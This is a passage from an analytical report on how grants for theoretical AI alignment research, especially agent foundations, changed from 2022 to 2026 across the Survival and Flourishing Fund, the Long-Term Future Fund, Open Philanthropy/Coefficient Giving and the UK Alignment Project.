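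Lightspeed's grants should be counted here because they were also Tallinn's money, and because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own evaluators knew that Lightspeed had already paid the three narrow recipients. The evaluators recommended $9.16 million in that half-year and nothing for those three, so leaving Lightspeed out would make the record look, misleadingly, like a steady climb from zero.

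Even the small rise in share disappears if one counts money due instead of recommendations. Under the fund's rules, Orthogonal was to receive both a speculation grant of $275,000 and a first Lightspeed payment of $438,000, a total of $713,000. That raises the narrow total for late 2023 to $1.08 million, or 5.1 percent of what the fund expected to distribute. In 2025 the only adjustment is for Payor, whose early grant was $8,000 above the recommendation, and the share comes to 4.8 percent.

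Several other Lightspeed entries are as hard to place as Medronho, including $269,200 for "Hebbar Cognition Theory", $32,500 for "Fox Agency Research" and $9,000 for a hackathon on "agency foundations". Counting these three would raise the narrow share of recommendations for late 2023 to 6.2 percent. Depending on whether the doubtful cases are counted, the share is 4.6 to 6.2 percent in 2023 and 4.9 to 7.7 percent in 2025. These ranges overlap too much to show a trend.

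These figures also cover only half of 2023. The fund distributed another $21 million in the first half of the year, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. If 4 percent of that went to agent foundations, the narrow count for all of 2023 would match the one for 2025, and the doubling in dollars would also disappear.

The fund distributed about $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 (including Lightspeed), $24 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Tallinn's giving peaked in 2023, when grants from other sources ran short, and then fell by more than 40 percent, so theorists who relied on this fund had their bad year in 2024, not in 2023 as the usual account suggests.

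The drop in 2024 may have been less severe than the table suggests, because a large grant can last more than a year. Payor received $266,000 in 2023, does not appear in 2024, and received $202,000 in 2025. That pattern would fit a researcher who still had money left in 2024 and didn't apply. But when funding for the field came back, it mostly went to other recipients. Payor is the only recipient in the narrow count for both 2023 and 2025, and Orthogonal, the largest 2023 recipient, is missing from both later tables.

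### How much depends on the evaluators

The panels changed between 2024 and 2025, and the breakdown by track gives a rough idea of how much that mattered.

Two of the Freedom Track's named evaluators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, served in both 2024 and 2025. That track gave 3.1 percent of its money to work in the narrow count in 2024 and 4.9 percent in 2025. None of the Main Track's named evaluators served in both years. It gave agent foundations none of its $11.78 million in 2024, then over $600,000, or 4.2 percent of its money, in 2025. The change in evaluators may explain the Main Track's larger increase. Better applications could also explain part of it, but I would expect them to have raised both tracks' shares similarly.

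The new Main Track included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who were among MIRI's leaders when it ended its agent foundations team the year before. The fund publishes its recommendations by panel, not by person, so the table doesn't show whether either of them backed the 2025 grants.

The broad count depends even more on a few people. In 2025, the three Freedom Track evaluators directed 92 percent of the money that the broad count adds to the narrow one, including nearly all of the PIBBSS and ACS Research grants. Tallinn let their panel direct $13.99 million, although the fund had planned for $2 million to $4 million. If the panel had kept to the planned amount, or if three other people had served on it, theory would probably have received much less money that year.

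These evaluators have little time for each application. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) admits that there was no way to investigate all the promising applications seriously, even by working more than the required hours. The load grew in 2026. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a round with over 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours for each evaluator, or about nine minutes per application, which is too little to assess a new theorem about self-modifying agents. Evaluators can concentrate on the applications that interest them, but for work this technical they must still rely on reputation and prior knowledge, which favours established names such as Wentworth over newcomers.

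### The 2026 round, and grants outside the tables

The fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but its budgets are a poor guide to its final totals. In 2025 it expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million and ended up recommending $34 million. It planned to announce the main 2026 results in September, but as of early December it does not appear to have published them. Its 2026 plans include new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but little about theory.

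A count for 2026 will need a second list, as the count for 2023 did. In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the S-Process for many donors at once. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) names Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the biggest funders of the platform's first round, and forecasts $15 million to $25 million in grants. The grants for that round had been decided by mid-November.

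Its rules suit independent researchers better, because they can apply without charitable status or a prior speculation grant. Habryka also hopes to run a round every three months. Evaluators may ignore applications outside the areas they know. This could help agent foundations, since an evaluator who understands the field would have more time for it, but if no such evaluator takes part, perhaps nobody will read the applications closely.

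None of these tables list rejected applicants. CORAL and AFFINE may have applied in 2024 and failed, or they may not have applied, and only a failed application would be evidence that the funding bar was too high for them. Without the number of applications, the rise from one recipient to six could reflect either greater generosity or more applicants. More applicants is plausible because MIRI's former researchers began looking for grants in mid-2024.

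The fund also makes some grants outside its S-Process rounds, through an Initiative Committee that doesn't take applications. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists extra amounts that the fund suggests other donors might give to the same applicants. Counting these amounts as grants would be an error.

The largest gap in these lists is that they leave out other donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025, more than eleven times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Less than 0.5% of that amount, spent on agent foundations, would have matched the total of all seven grants in the narrow count.

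## Small grants to individual researchers

Independent researchers who apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund need a charity to receive the money. The Long-Term Future Fund paid people directly, and anyone could apply without an introduction. Its records are the best single guide to how independent researchers fared after 2022. The fund closed in 2026 with several million dollars unspent, so a shortage of money can't fully explain how they fared.

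### Half the chance of a grant

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the eleven months when funding was scarcest. The table compares its figures with those Bergal and colleagues gave for the previous sixteen months.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
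| Paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants per month | 20 | 13 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The fund's monthly spending and monthly number of grants both fell by a little over a third, so the average grant barely changed.

The acceptance rate fell further, by almost half, because more people were applying. The fund received 825 applications in the eleven months, or 75 a month, and accepted 159. The earlier figures imply that it had been receiving at least 55 applications a month, and perhaps 62, since some accepted applicants never collect their money. At the earlier acceptance rate, the fund would have accepted about 309, so if the applicants were as good as before, some 150 people missed out on a grant they would have won a year earlier.

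The fund turned down 153 of the 825 applications without a full review. Excluding such applications, the acceptance rate still fell by more than half, from 50 percent to 23.7 percent.

### How the funding bar rose and fell

The funding bar is the quality a grant must reach to be approved. The Long-Term Future Fund thinks of this bar in terms of how much it can spend in six months. It funds the best applications first and works down until the money runs out. When it has less to spend, the bar rises even if the applications are equally good.

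According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because there was less money for long-term causes generally. It then raised the bar several more times because it was short of cash itself, and the bar peaked around September 2023.

At one point during the shortage, the managers put on hold applications they would have funded with more money, roughly the bottom 40 percent of those above the bar. Not every applicant knew about this. In a discussion under the previous payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) apologised to an applicant who had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The median response time in the previous period had been 29 days.

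Donations then lowered the fund's bar for grants. Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million. According to EA Funds, which runs the fund, donors had used up the whole offer by 21 December 2023. That implies other donors gave $1.75 million, for a total of $5.25 million, nearly as much as the fund paid out in the eleven months.

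By spring 2024 the fund's bar for grants was back at about its early 2023 level. The managers had previously published a list of hypothetical grants they would narrowly reject, and they now told donors they would narrowly accept them. But the bar had already risen once by early 2023, so someone who would only just have won a grant in mid-2022 could still have been rejected in 2024. The fund had reversed the rise caused by its own cash shortage, but not the earlier rise caused by the wider fall in funding.

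The new level was not secure either. The fund had been distancing itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023, partly to become more independent. Yet two thirds of the money raised through the match came from Open Philanthropy, and the matching offer had now run out. Zhang, the report's main author, expected the funding bar to vary more than it had in 2022 and earlier, and to depend more on individual donors.

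### Four stipends in two years

The fund had paid Logan Smith, for example, a stipend of $40,000 every six months for two years. That is $160,000 in total, or about $6,700 a month.

Smith's research subject changed over time. One stipend paid for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. An October 2023 grant paid for work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can understand. Smith and collaborators published a paper showing that the method worked on language models, and similar work from Anthropic appeared at about the same time. Zhang thought this line of research was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, but a senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable.

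An employer could also have let Smith change subject, but Smith needed new approval from the fund every six months. Suppose a good researcher has an 80 percent chance of renewal each time, a hypothetical figure. Two years of funding would require three renewals, so only about half of those who won a first stipend (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent) would still have one at the end. This may be tolerable for an experiment that produces a paper within six months. It is less suitable for a theorist whose problem might take five years, because there may be little to show at each renewal.

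### Who got the money: theory against experiments

A longer version of the same report, *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024), lists 122 grants awarded between May 2023 and April 2024, totalling $4.63 million. Half were for less than $30,000. Of the 122, 85 went to named individuals, 13 to organisations and 24 to anonymous recipients. The breakdown below sorts all the grants by stated purpose, usually a sentence or two that the applicant wrote.

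| Main purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2 | $250,000 | 5% |
| Other theoretical alignment research | 8 | $355,000 | 8% |
| Possibly theoretical | 6 | $204,000 | 4% |
| Experiments on AI models, and tools for them | 50 | $2,058,000 | 44% |
| Governance, biosecurity, training, outreach and unclear | 56 | $1,762,000 | 38% |

The two agent foundations grants went to John Wentworth and Cole Wyeth. Wentworth received $200,000 for another year's work on shared abstractions, whose longer-term aims included a theory of agents. Wyeth received $50,000 towards a doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He aimed to extend the model to agents that can reason about themselves, and so to understand AI systems that modify themselves.

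The eight other theory grants include $32,000 each for Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq, who were looking for a formal definition of modularity in neural networks. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas received $14,880 each to study Goodhart effects, the problems that arise when a system optimizes hard for an imperfect measure of what people want. The other four went to Timaeus, PIBBSS and two individuals working on singular learning theory. The six doubtful cases include an $82,298 stipend for research on "value lock-in" and a $53,400 grant to two people who planned both to formalise disempowerment and to train models on it. Counting all six as theory would raise theory's share to 17 percent.

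Experimental projects received 25 times as many grants as agent foundations and five times as many as all clearly theoretical work. Some of the experimental grants went to people still learning the methods, so these ratios don't compare numbers of established researchers.

Agent foundations' share of the fund's recommended dollars did not fall during the squeeze. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund recommended about $418,000 for agent foundations by the narrow count, or 3.2 percent of its total. In the later period, it recommended $250,000, or 4.0 percent of $6.29 million.

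Wentworth accounts for most of that, however. The earlier total covered seven grants, and without Wentworth's it would be $238,000 over six. The later total covers two grants, and without Wentworth's only Wyeth's $50,000 remains. About two thirds of that was for tuition, which left Wyeth roughly $17,000 to live on for the year. Wentworth, an established theorist, got a raise from $180,000 to $200,000, and the fund paid for very little else in the field. A few of the anonymous grants, or the 13 that the fund did not disclose at all, could change this picture, since one more stipend would raise the number of recipients from two to three.

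Agent foundations received only two grants, but their terms were relatively good. Both lasted a year, whereas only four of the 50 experimental grants specify a term that long. By contrast, the fund paid Kwa and Thomas after they had finished the work. Retrospective grants suit theory because funders don't have to predict which research will be good, but they're only useful to people who can support themselves in the meantime.

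### From spring 2024 to the fund's closure

The easing of the bar in spring 2024 does not seem to have started a full recovery. EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The two periods in the first table account for 468 of those grants and $17.5 million. The remaining 350 or so grants, worth about $17.5 million, have to cover both the years before 2022 and the roughly 28 months from April 2024 to the summer of 2026.

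After March 2024, the fund gave less per month on average than the $760,000 and 20 grants it had averaged before the squeeze. Even if it had given nothing before 2022, it could have paid at most about $625,000 and made 13 grants a month after March 2024. Those limits rise to about $690,000 and 15 grants if the lifetime total leaves out the grants kept off the public record. The true figures must be lower, because the fund made many grants before 2022, including two to Alexander Turner.

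The Long-Term Future Fund's terms also became harder for individuals. In early 2025 it tried fixed rounds instead of rolling applications, partly to reconsider its bar for funding as the funding environment changed. People who applied by 15 February would hear by 31 March, and the fund planned to pay out most of the money by the end of April. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the application page ruled out any grant that ran past 31 August 2025. A researcher whose money arrived at the end of April would therefore get four months of support, less than the six that Smith used to get.

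The fund later paused its grantmaking. EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, from around August 2025, gave priority after the pause to registered charities in the United States and Britain "for operational reasons". Individuals could still apply but should expect a longer wait. This probably hurt independent researchers more than a somewhat higher bar for funding would have, because a charity with several donors can survive a late payment more easily than a person with one stipend.

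The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced its closure in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gives several reasons. Few others made AI safety grants when the fund began, but several funders now make many. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. The grants Parikh was most excited about, including grants to individuals, often created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh increasingly considered only grants the Centre could handle.

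Lack of money isn't on the list. The fund had about $3.7 million left, enough for more than seven months at its pace in 2023 and early 2024. In the summer of 2023, it had about $1 million and couldn't fund all its good applicants. Three years later, it had the money but lacked people who wanted to spend their time making small grants under those legal constraints. The two problems might look the same to a researcher waiting for an answer, but more donations would have fixed only the first.

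### Where an individual can apply now

The closure matters less if other funders have taken over the same work. The obvious successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with about $1 million, most of it from the old fund's balance. It accepts applications at any time, including from individuals, and expects most grants to be under $150,000. At the old fund's average of $38,000 per grant, $1 million would pay for about 26 grants, which is roughly two months of grantmaking at the old fund's pace in 2023 and early 2024. EA Funds is trying to raise much more.

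Most of the remaining $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and other projects through the first round of *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka's new platform. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the old fund's managers still make grants part-time, planned to contribute about $2 million. The $15 million to $25 million expected in one round could easily replace what the Long-Term Future Fund used to spend on individuals, although individuals share it with organisations of every size and with causes well outside AI.

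Lightcone Commons lets a donor give someone they trust a budget for immediate grants between rounds, so a researcher doesn't have to wait three months for rent money. If the trusted person gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round recommends money for the same researcher, the first $10,000 of that money refills the budget. The trusted person risks losing part of the budget if they choose badly.

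Manifund, a regranting platform, works similarly. It gives chosen people, called regrantors, a pool of money to pass on to projects they select. Manifund's list of its regrantors' larger grants in 2025 and early 2026 includes three for conceptual work, totalling $45,000: $25,000 for PIBBSS, $15,000 for a residency at Groundless and $5,000 for the Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar. One regrantor gave $85,000 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI. The three conceptual grants all went to programmes, which may have given theorists a few weeks of work or company, but none was a researcher's salary.

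*Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders last updated in March, lists dozens of others. Many are venture investors, start-up incubators or funds for journalists, which are no use to theoretical researchers. Two of the more promising funders were taking applications at any time. The AI Alignment Foundation offers grants and fiscal sponsorship to independent researchers working on neglected approaches. The Foresight Institute offers funding, a workplace and computing power in San Francisco or Berlin. The directory gives no amounts for either, so they can't count towards a recovery in dollars. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund was closed to applications when the directory was updated, so new applicants could get its money only indirectly, once Lightcone Commons opened in July.

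The directory also marks Lightspeed Grants as inactive, a programme that had done a great deal to ease the funding shortage. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, almost twice what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in its eleven lean months. Much of that went to organisations and some to individual theorists. Lightspeed never ran a second round, so independent researchers looking for money in 2024 had lost one large source, while the Long-Term Future Fund had only partly recovered.

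### Why experimenters recovered first

Losing a grant matters less than it used to for independent researchers who run experiments, because they have more alternatives. Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the people the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. By then the fund's managers had raised their bar for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, because other funders and employers had become more interested in it. They described the change as mild to moderate and meant partly to encourage work on other agendas.

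Each interpretability grant the fund declined left money for other work, which in principle should have helped theorists. The 122 grants show little sign of this, though most of them probably came too early to reflect the change. An experimenter who published something useful on a six-month stipend might leave the grant system for a salaried job. With MIRI about to end its agent foundations team, theorists were more likely to apply for another grant when one ended.

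The new funds' priorities may add to the difference. EA Funds argues that AI safety already has many ways of finding and training people but too few organisations that can hire them, so the Transformative AI Fund is especially interested in founders. A theorist who wants two years of uninterrupted research is eligible, but isn't the sort of applicant the fund was set up to find. A small group that wants to employ several theorists might do better.

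Theorists also depend more on being known to the person who reads their application. A new manager can judge an experimenter's results for themselves, at least roughly. But Habryka's support for Vanessa Kosoy rested more on trust than on the mathematics, and a new team can't inherit that trust. One reason Parikh gave for closing the old fund instead of handing over its name was that its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Habryka and Parikh both planned to take part in the first Lightcone Commons round, so an established theorist may have a better chance there than at the old fund's official successor. A newcomer has to persuade strangers at either one.

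## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research

In February 2025, while the Long-Term Future Fund was trying out fixed rounds, Open Philanthropy invited anyone with a technical AI safety project to apply for funding from a pool of about $40 million. It planned to spend the money over five months, or about $8 million a month, roughly sixteen times the Long-Term Future Fund's monthly payouts during the 2023 squeeze. The rules were much more favorable to experimental research than to agent foundations.

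### One main donor, and its limits

Open Philanthropy had mostly funded theory through institutions such as MIRI and, in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, and those institutions chose which theorists to employ. With an open call, Open Philanthropy would have to judge the theorists itself.

Open Philanthropy also had to keep its main donor comfortable. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few small causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and stopped planning to enter new ones. Open Philanthropy then told applicants that it would have a higher bar for grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. Moskovitz worried less about the money than about the time and stress of defending work he wasn't convinced by.

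Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving to AI safety, and agent foundations does not seem to have been among the causes it stopped funding. But grantmakers now had one more reason to pass over obscure theoretical projects, even ones they liked.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to reflect its growing number of donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, out of a total of more than $1 billion. These donors may fund projects that Good Ventures wouldn't, but roughly four fifths of the money still came from Good Ventures.

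### A 300-word application

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) initially asked for only 300 words and promised an answer within about two weeks. Applicants could submit as many ideas as they liked. Open Philanthropy then invited full proposals for the promising ones and aimed to decide within roughly two months. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough.

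The money could pay for computing, a single project, a new professor's laboratory, an existing research organisation or the launch of a new one. The project grants suited independent researchers best, because they covered "salaries (for you and your collaborators)" for six months to two years. The Long-Term Future Fund's stipends to Logan Smith lasted six months each.

Open Philanthropy's grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, so the usual minimum was above the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of $38,000. A theorist who needed six months of living costs might be asking for less than Open Philanthropy normally gave. It also had a separate programme for individuals who wanted to build a career in these subjects.

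Applications closed on 15 April, but Open Philanthropy accepted revised ones until July and considered full proposals into August and September. Grantmakers' time, rather than money, was scarce this time, and Open Philanthropy warned that its funding bar would rise in those last months because staff were moving to other projects.

### Four theoretical areas out of 21

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five groups. The first three groups cover attacks on AI models and defences against them, sophisticated misbehaviour such as pretending to be aligned, and ways of seeing what happens inside a model. The fourth covers research into principled reasons to trust AI systems, and the fifth covers areas that didn't fit elsewhere. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourite areas and put a dagger beside three for which it would have a high bar. It encouraged applicants who had a choice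 to avoid those three.

Seventeen of the areas are mainly experimental, although one of them, on very small "toy" networks, leaves room for mathematical analysis. The other four are mainly theoretical or conceptual.

| Area | Mark | Research wanted | Place of agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Star | Ways to calculate probabilities too small to measure by sampling | Absent |
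| Theory of inductive biases | None | Mathematical accounts of what training tends to produce | Implied at most, through questions about how goals arise |
| Conceptual clarity about risks | Dagger | Careful writing on risks and research plans, and possibly research on agency | Described but not named |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Entirely new research agendas | Possible |

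Theory got one of the eight stars and two of the three daggers.

The starred area, estimating the probability of rare failures, shows what kind of theory Open Philanthropy liked. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses. A tester sampling at random would need about a billion runs to expect to see it once. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied ways to estimate such probabilities, including one that models the network's internal activity on ordinary runs and extrapolates to the rare case. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy calls this a favourite topic for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It preferred test cases where brute-force sampling still works, so that researchers could compare an estimate with the right answer, which nobody can do for a theorem about self-rewriting superintelligence.

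Inductive biases are the tendencies that determine which of the many networks that fit the training data a training process will find. A good theory of them might help researchers predict how likely training is to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well for now in order to pursue other goals later. Open Philanthropy would consider such theory only if it didn't rely heavily on unrealistic assumptions, and it expected researchers to check their claims against real networks. It believed that experiments were usually a more sensible way to study current models, but accepted that no experiment can cover every input. Groups that work on singular learning theory, such as Timaeus, could apply under this heading without changing much.

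### Where agency research came in

Open Philanthropy mentions agent foundations near the end of the conceptual area, after a long list of other topics, saying it "may also be interested" in foundational research on agency and intelligence. Its sample questions include how to identify agents, whether an AI's goals might be represented separately from its beliefs, and which superintelligent minds are "reflectively stable". The tiling theorists study that last question. The call's main page summarises the area without mentioning agency, so a theorist who read only the summary could easily have missed the invitation.

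Applicants proposing theories of agents needed "a strong track record of making progress in philosophically challenging domains", while the call as a whole welcomed people who had "barely thought about" its topics. A newcomer therefore had a much better chance with an experiment than with a theory. Open Philanthropy also preferred theoretical proposals with some link to experiments, and suggested that applicants test methods for identifying agents in simulated worlds where something like agency emerges.

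Open Philanthropy also required every project to study large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or to have "insights that are plausibly transferable to LLMs". Demski and colleagues would easily meet the track record requirement but might struggle to meet this one, because their results concern idealised agents.

Open Philanthropy said it set the high bar because the topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and because the funder "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The second reason matches the trouble it had in assessing MIRI's work in 2017. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers, two of the team's programme officers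 were Max Nadeau, who had worked on robustness and interpretability, and Jake Mendel, who had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A funder without the right expertise should be careful, but its caution is weak evidence about the quality of the field.

The complaint about tractability is stronger, because work on self-modifying agents has progressed slowly. But Open Philanthropy's reasons for the call partly answer it. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy says it is far from confident that any existing technique will still work on AI far more capable than people, and asks for fundamental research towards a more principled theory. If lessons from current models may not carry over to much more capable ones, requiring a connection to current models will exclude some of the research best suited to that problem.

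Open Philanthropy also noted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might still be enough time. MIRI's leaders had ended their team a year earlier because they expected there would not be. Open Philanthropy's objection in early 2025 was therefore that agency research was hard to do and hard to judge, and a strong applicant could at least try to rebut that.

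Researchers could also apply under the moonshot area. Open Philanthropy again asked for a track record, along with a plausible way to prevent or avoid scheming and some chance of real-world feedback. It expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, during which a researcher could write up the idea, consult advisers and look for co-founders. Such a grant would have been useful to someone who had just left MIRI, although they would still have faced the harder application afterwards.

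Researchers commenting on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* disagreed about the call's moonshots. One regretted that so few areas were about making AI do what its developers intend, but didn't expect much from the moonshots either. Another preferred the moonshots, arguing that AI companies would find the easier techniques themselves if those techniques were useful, but later conceded being at least somewhat wrong about them.

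Two other suggestions in the thread would probably have helped independent theorists more than an extra star. One was to pay for research after it was done, when its value was clearer, which would reduce the problem of judging proposals. The other was to give more to the Long-Term Future Fund, which was already set up to pay individuals.

### What is known about the grants

Coefficient Giving reports that its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The average grant in 2025 was therefore a little under $785,000, about twenty times the average at the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient Giving says the call contributed to the increase.

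The technical team's $157 million total for the year includes grants unrelated to the call. If Open Philanthropy spent the $40 million it had planned, the call accounted for about a quarter of that total. It may well have spent more, since it had said it could. The increase also looks larger because, according to the letter, the team had a slow start before 2025.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how much it granted through the call, how many people applied or how the money was divided among the 21 areas. It also doesn't seem to have counted the individuals or theory groups among the recipients. These figures can't be worked out from its grants database, because Open Philanthropy gave each entry a title, a recipient, a broad focus area, an amount and a date, but no label for the call or the research area. The focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" covers both mathematical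 work and computing hardware.

Some grant titles show what the money was for. In July 2025 the database listed $1.65 million for the University of Texas at Austin to study AI safety and computational complexity theory, which concerns how much computing different problems require, and $2.59 million for computing resources at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy also recorded two grants to Timaeus for operating expenses, totalling $1,557,000, probably from around the beginning of 2025.

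The Texas and Timaeus grants belong in the broad count but not the narrow one, though Timaeus also runs many experiments. If these grants were all made in 2025, they total $3.2 million, or 2 percent of that year's technical safety funding. There may be other theory grants with less obvious titles.

The ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving* reports a $1 million grant for Maksym Andriushchenko to study the safety of autonomous LLM agents. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a project on safer and more reliable agentic systems. It isn't clear whether either grant came through the call, but the guide cites Andriushchenko's earlier work in its first area. A search of grant lists for "agent" will probably return many results like these, because the word now usually means a language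 model that carries out tasks.

Agent foundations is small enough that a modest share of this money would have transformed it. Just 2.8 percent of the $157 million would match what Open Philanthropy was giving MIRI each year in 2020, and MIRI spent much of that on other kinds of research. Two or three grants could add up to that much. The public record doesn't rule out such grants, but it gives no reason to assume Open Philanthropy made them.

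### Easier to apply, harder to stay with theory

The call improved access to funding in a field where grants had often depended on whether Oliver Habryka or Jaan Tallinn's evaluators already knew the applicant's work. Anyone could send 300 words without an introduction, a finished proposal or a previous career in safety. Individuals could ask for salaries, and grants could last long enough for work on a difficult problem.

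The call also gave researchers a strong incentive to choose certain topics. Most mathematicians who needed the money and could work on either rare misbehaviour or reflective stability would choose rare misbehaviour. Open Philanthropy was eager to receive proposals on that topic and suggested problems with checkable answers. For reflective stability, it required a philosophical track record, admitted it might not recognise a good proposal and recommended picking another category.

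This would happen even if Open Philanthropy rejected no applications for agent foundations. A complete list of rejections would therefore understate the effect, because it would omit people who changed their plans after reading the guide and people who decided that the high bar made it not worth writing 300 words. The second group should probably have tried anyway, since so little writing was required.

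The chief executive's letter suggests that the emphasis on experiments was deliberate. Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that more capable AI had made experimental safety work more tractable. It thought technical progress was now limited mainly by money and people rather than by a lack of useful research paradigms. Agent foundations is largely an attempt to find a better paradigm, so a funder that believes useful ones already exist has much less reason to fund it.

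The call gave theorists of neural networks a large funder with some enthusiasm for their work. Theorists of agents could also apply, but Open Philanthropy fairly clearly advised them not to. Its money for experiments might still have helped them indirectly by leaving other donors freer to support theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did give more to agent foundations that year, but its tables don't show any connection to Open Philanthropy's spending.

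### Founders and mathematicians in 2026

The budget has since grown again. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These totals cover more than the technical team's work, so they are not directly comparable with its $157 million.

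Besides the $160 million for Resolution, one 2026 grant bears directly on theory. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The institute is called the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The grant is six times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's seven agent foundations grants in 2025 combined. For now it belongs in the broad count at most, since the institute could work on many things besides agents.

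Evidently Coefficient Giving will fund mathematics quickly when someone eminent proposes an institution. It shows a similar preference in its newest call, which opened in September 2026. *About Project Tailwind* describes the call as a search for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the smallest grants as $200,000 to $2 million, usually for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Larger grants run to $200 million or more. Individuals can apply for the smallest grants before they have set up a legal entity, and they can propose ideas that aren't on the funder's list.

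A group of former MIRI researchers who wanted to build an institute could fit this description. Even the minimum of $11,000 to $22,000 a month would be too large for one person who wanted to think about reflective stability for a year, and they would have to become a manager to justify it. Another appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, begins its list of gaps with policy work in neglected countries, model specifications and information security. Coefficient Giving also has a programme that takes applications from individuals at any time for work that builds up the field, but it is "not primarily intended to fund direct work".

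Coefficient Giving may have become better at judging theory. Its grantmakers now include Matt MacDermott, whose 2023 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was for agent foundations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it, which should help projects that one knowledgeable person likes and most others don't understand. However, the funder says staff time is the main limit on its work. A grantmaker with a few free days can spend them on a $70 million renewal for an experimental laboratory or on a $100,000 proposal about self-modifying agents, which may well take longer to understand.

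## Research calls backed by governments and companies

In July 2025, while Open Philanthropy was still considering proposals for its own call, the British government launched the Alignment Project, a fund much more receptive to theory than that call. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs the fund.

The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving's larger figure for that year covers technical safety more widely. By February 2026, new partners had brought the fund to £27 million, or about $36 million, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025. The backers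 include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### What the research agenda asks for

The AI Security Institute wanted research on how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do. Its *Our priority research areas* breaks these problems into questions for different disciplines, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, including computational complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, cryptography and cognitive science. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on the alignment forum LessWrong, the institute wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

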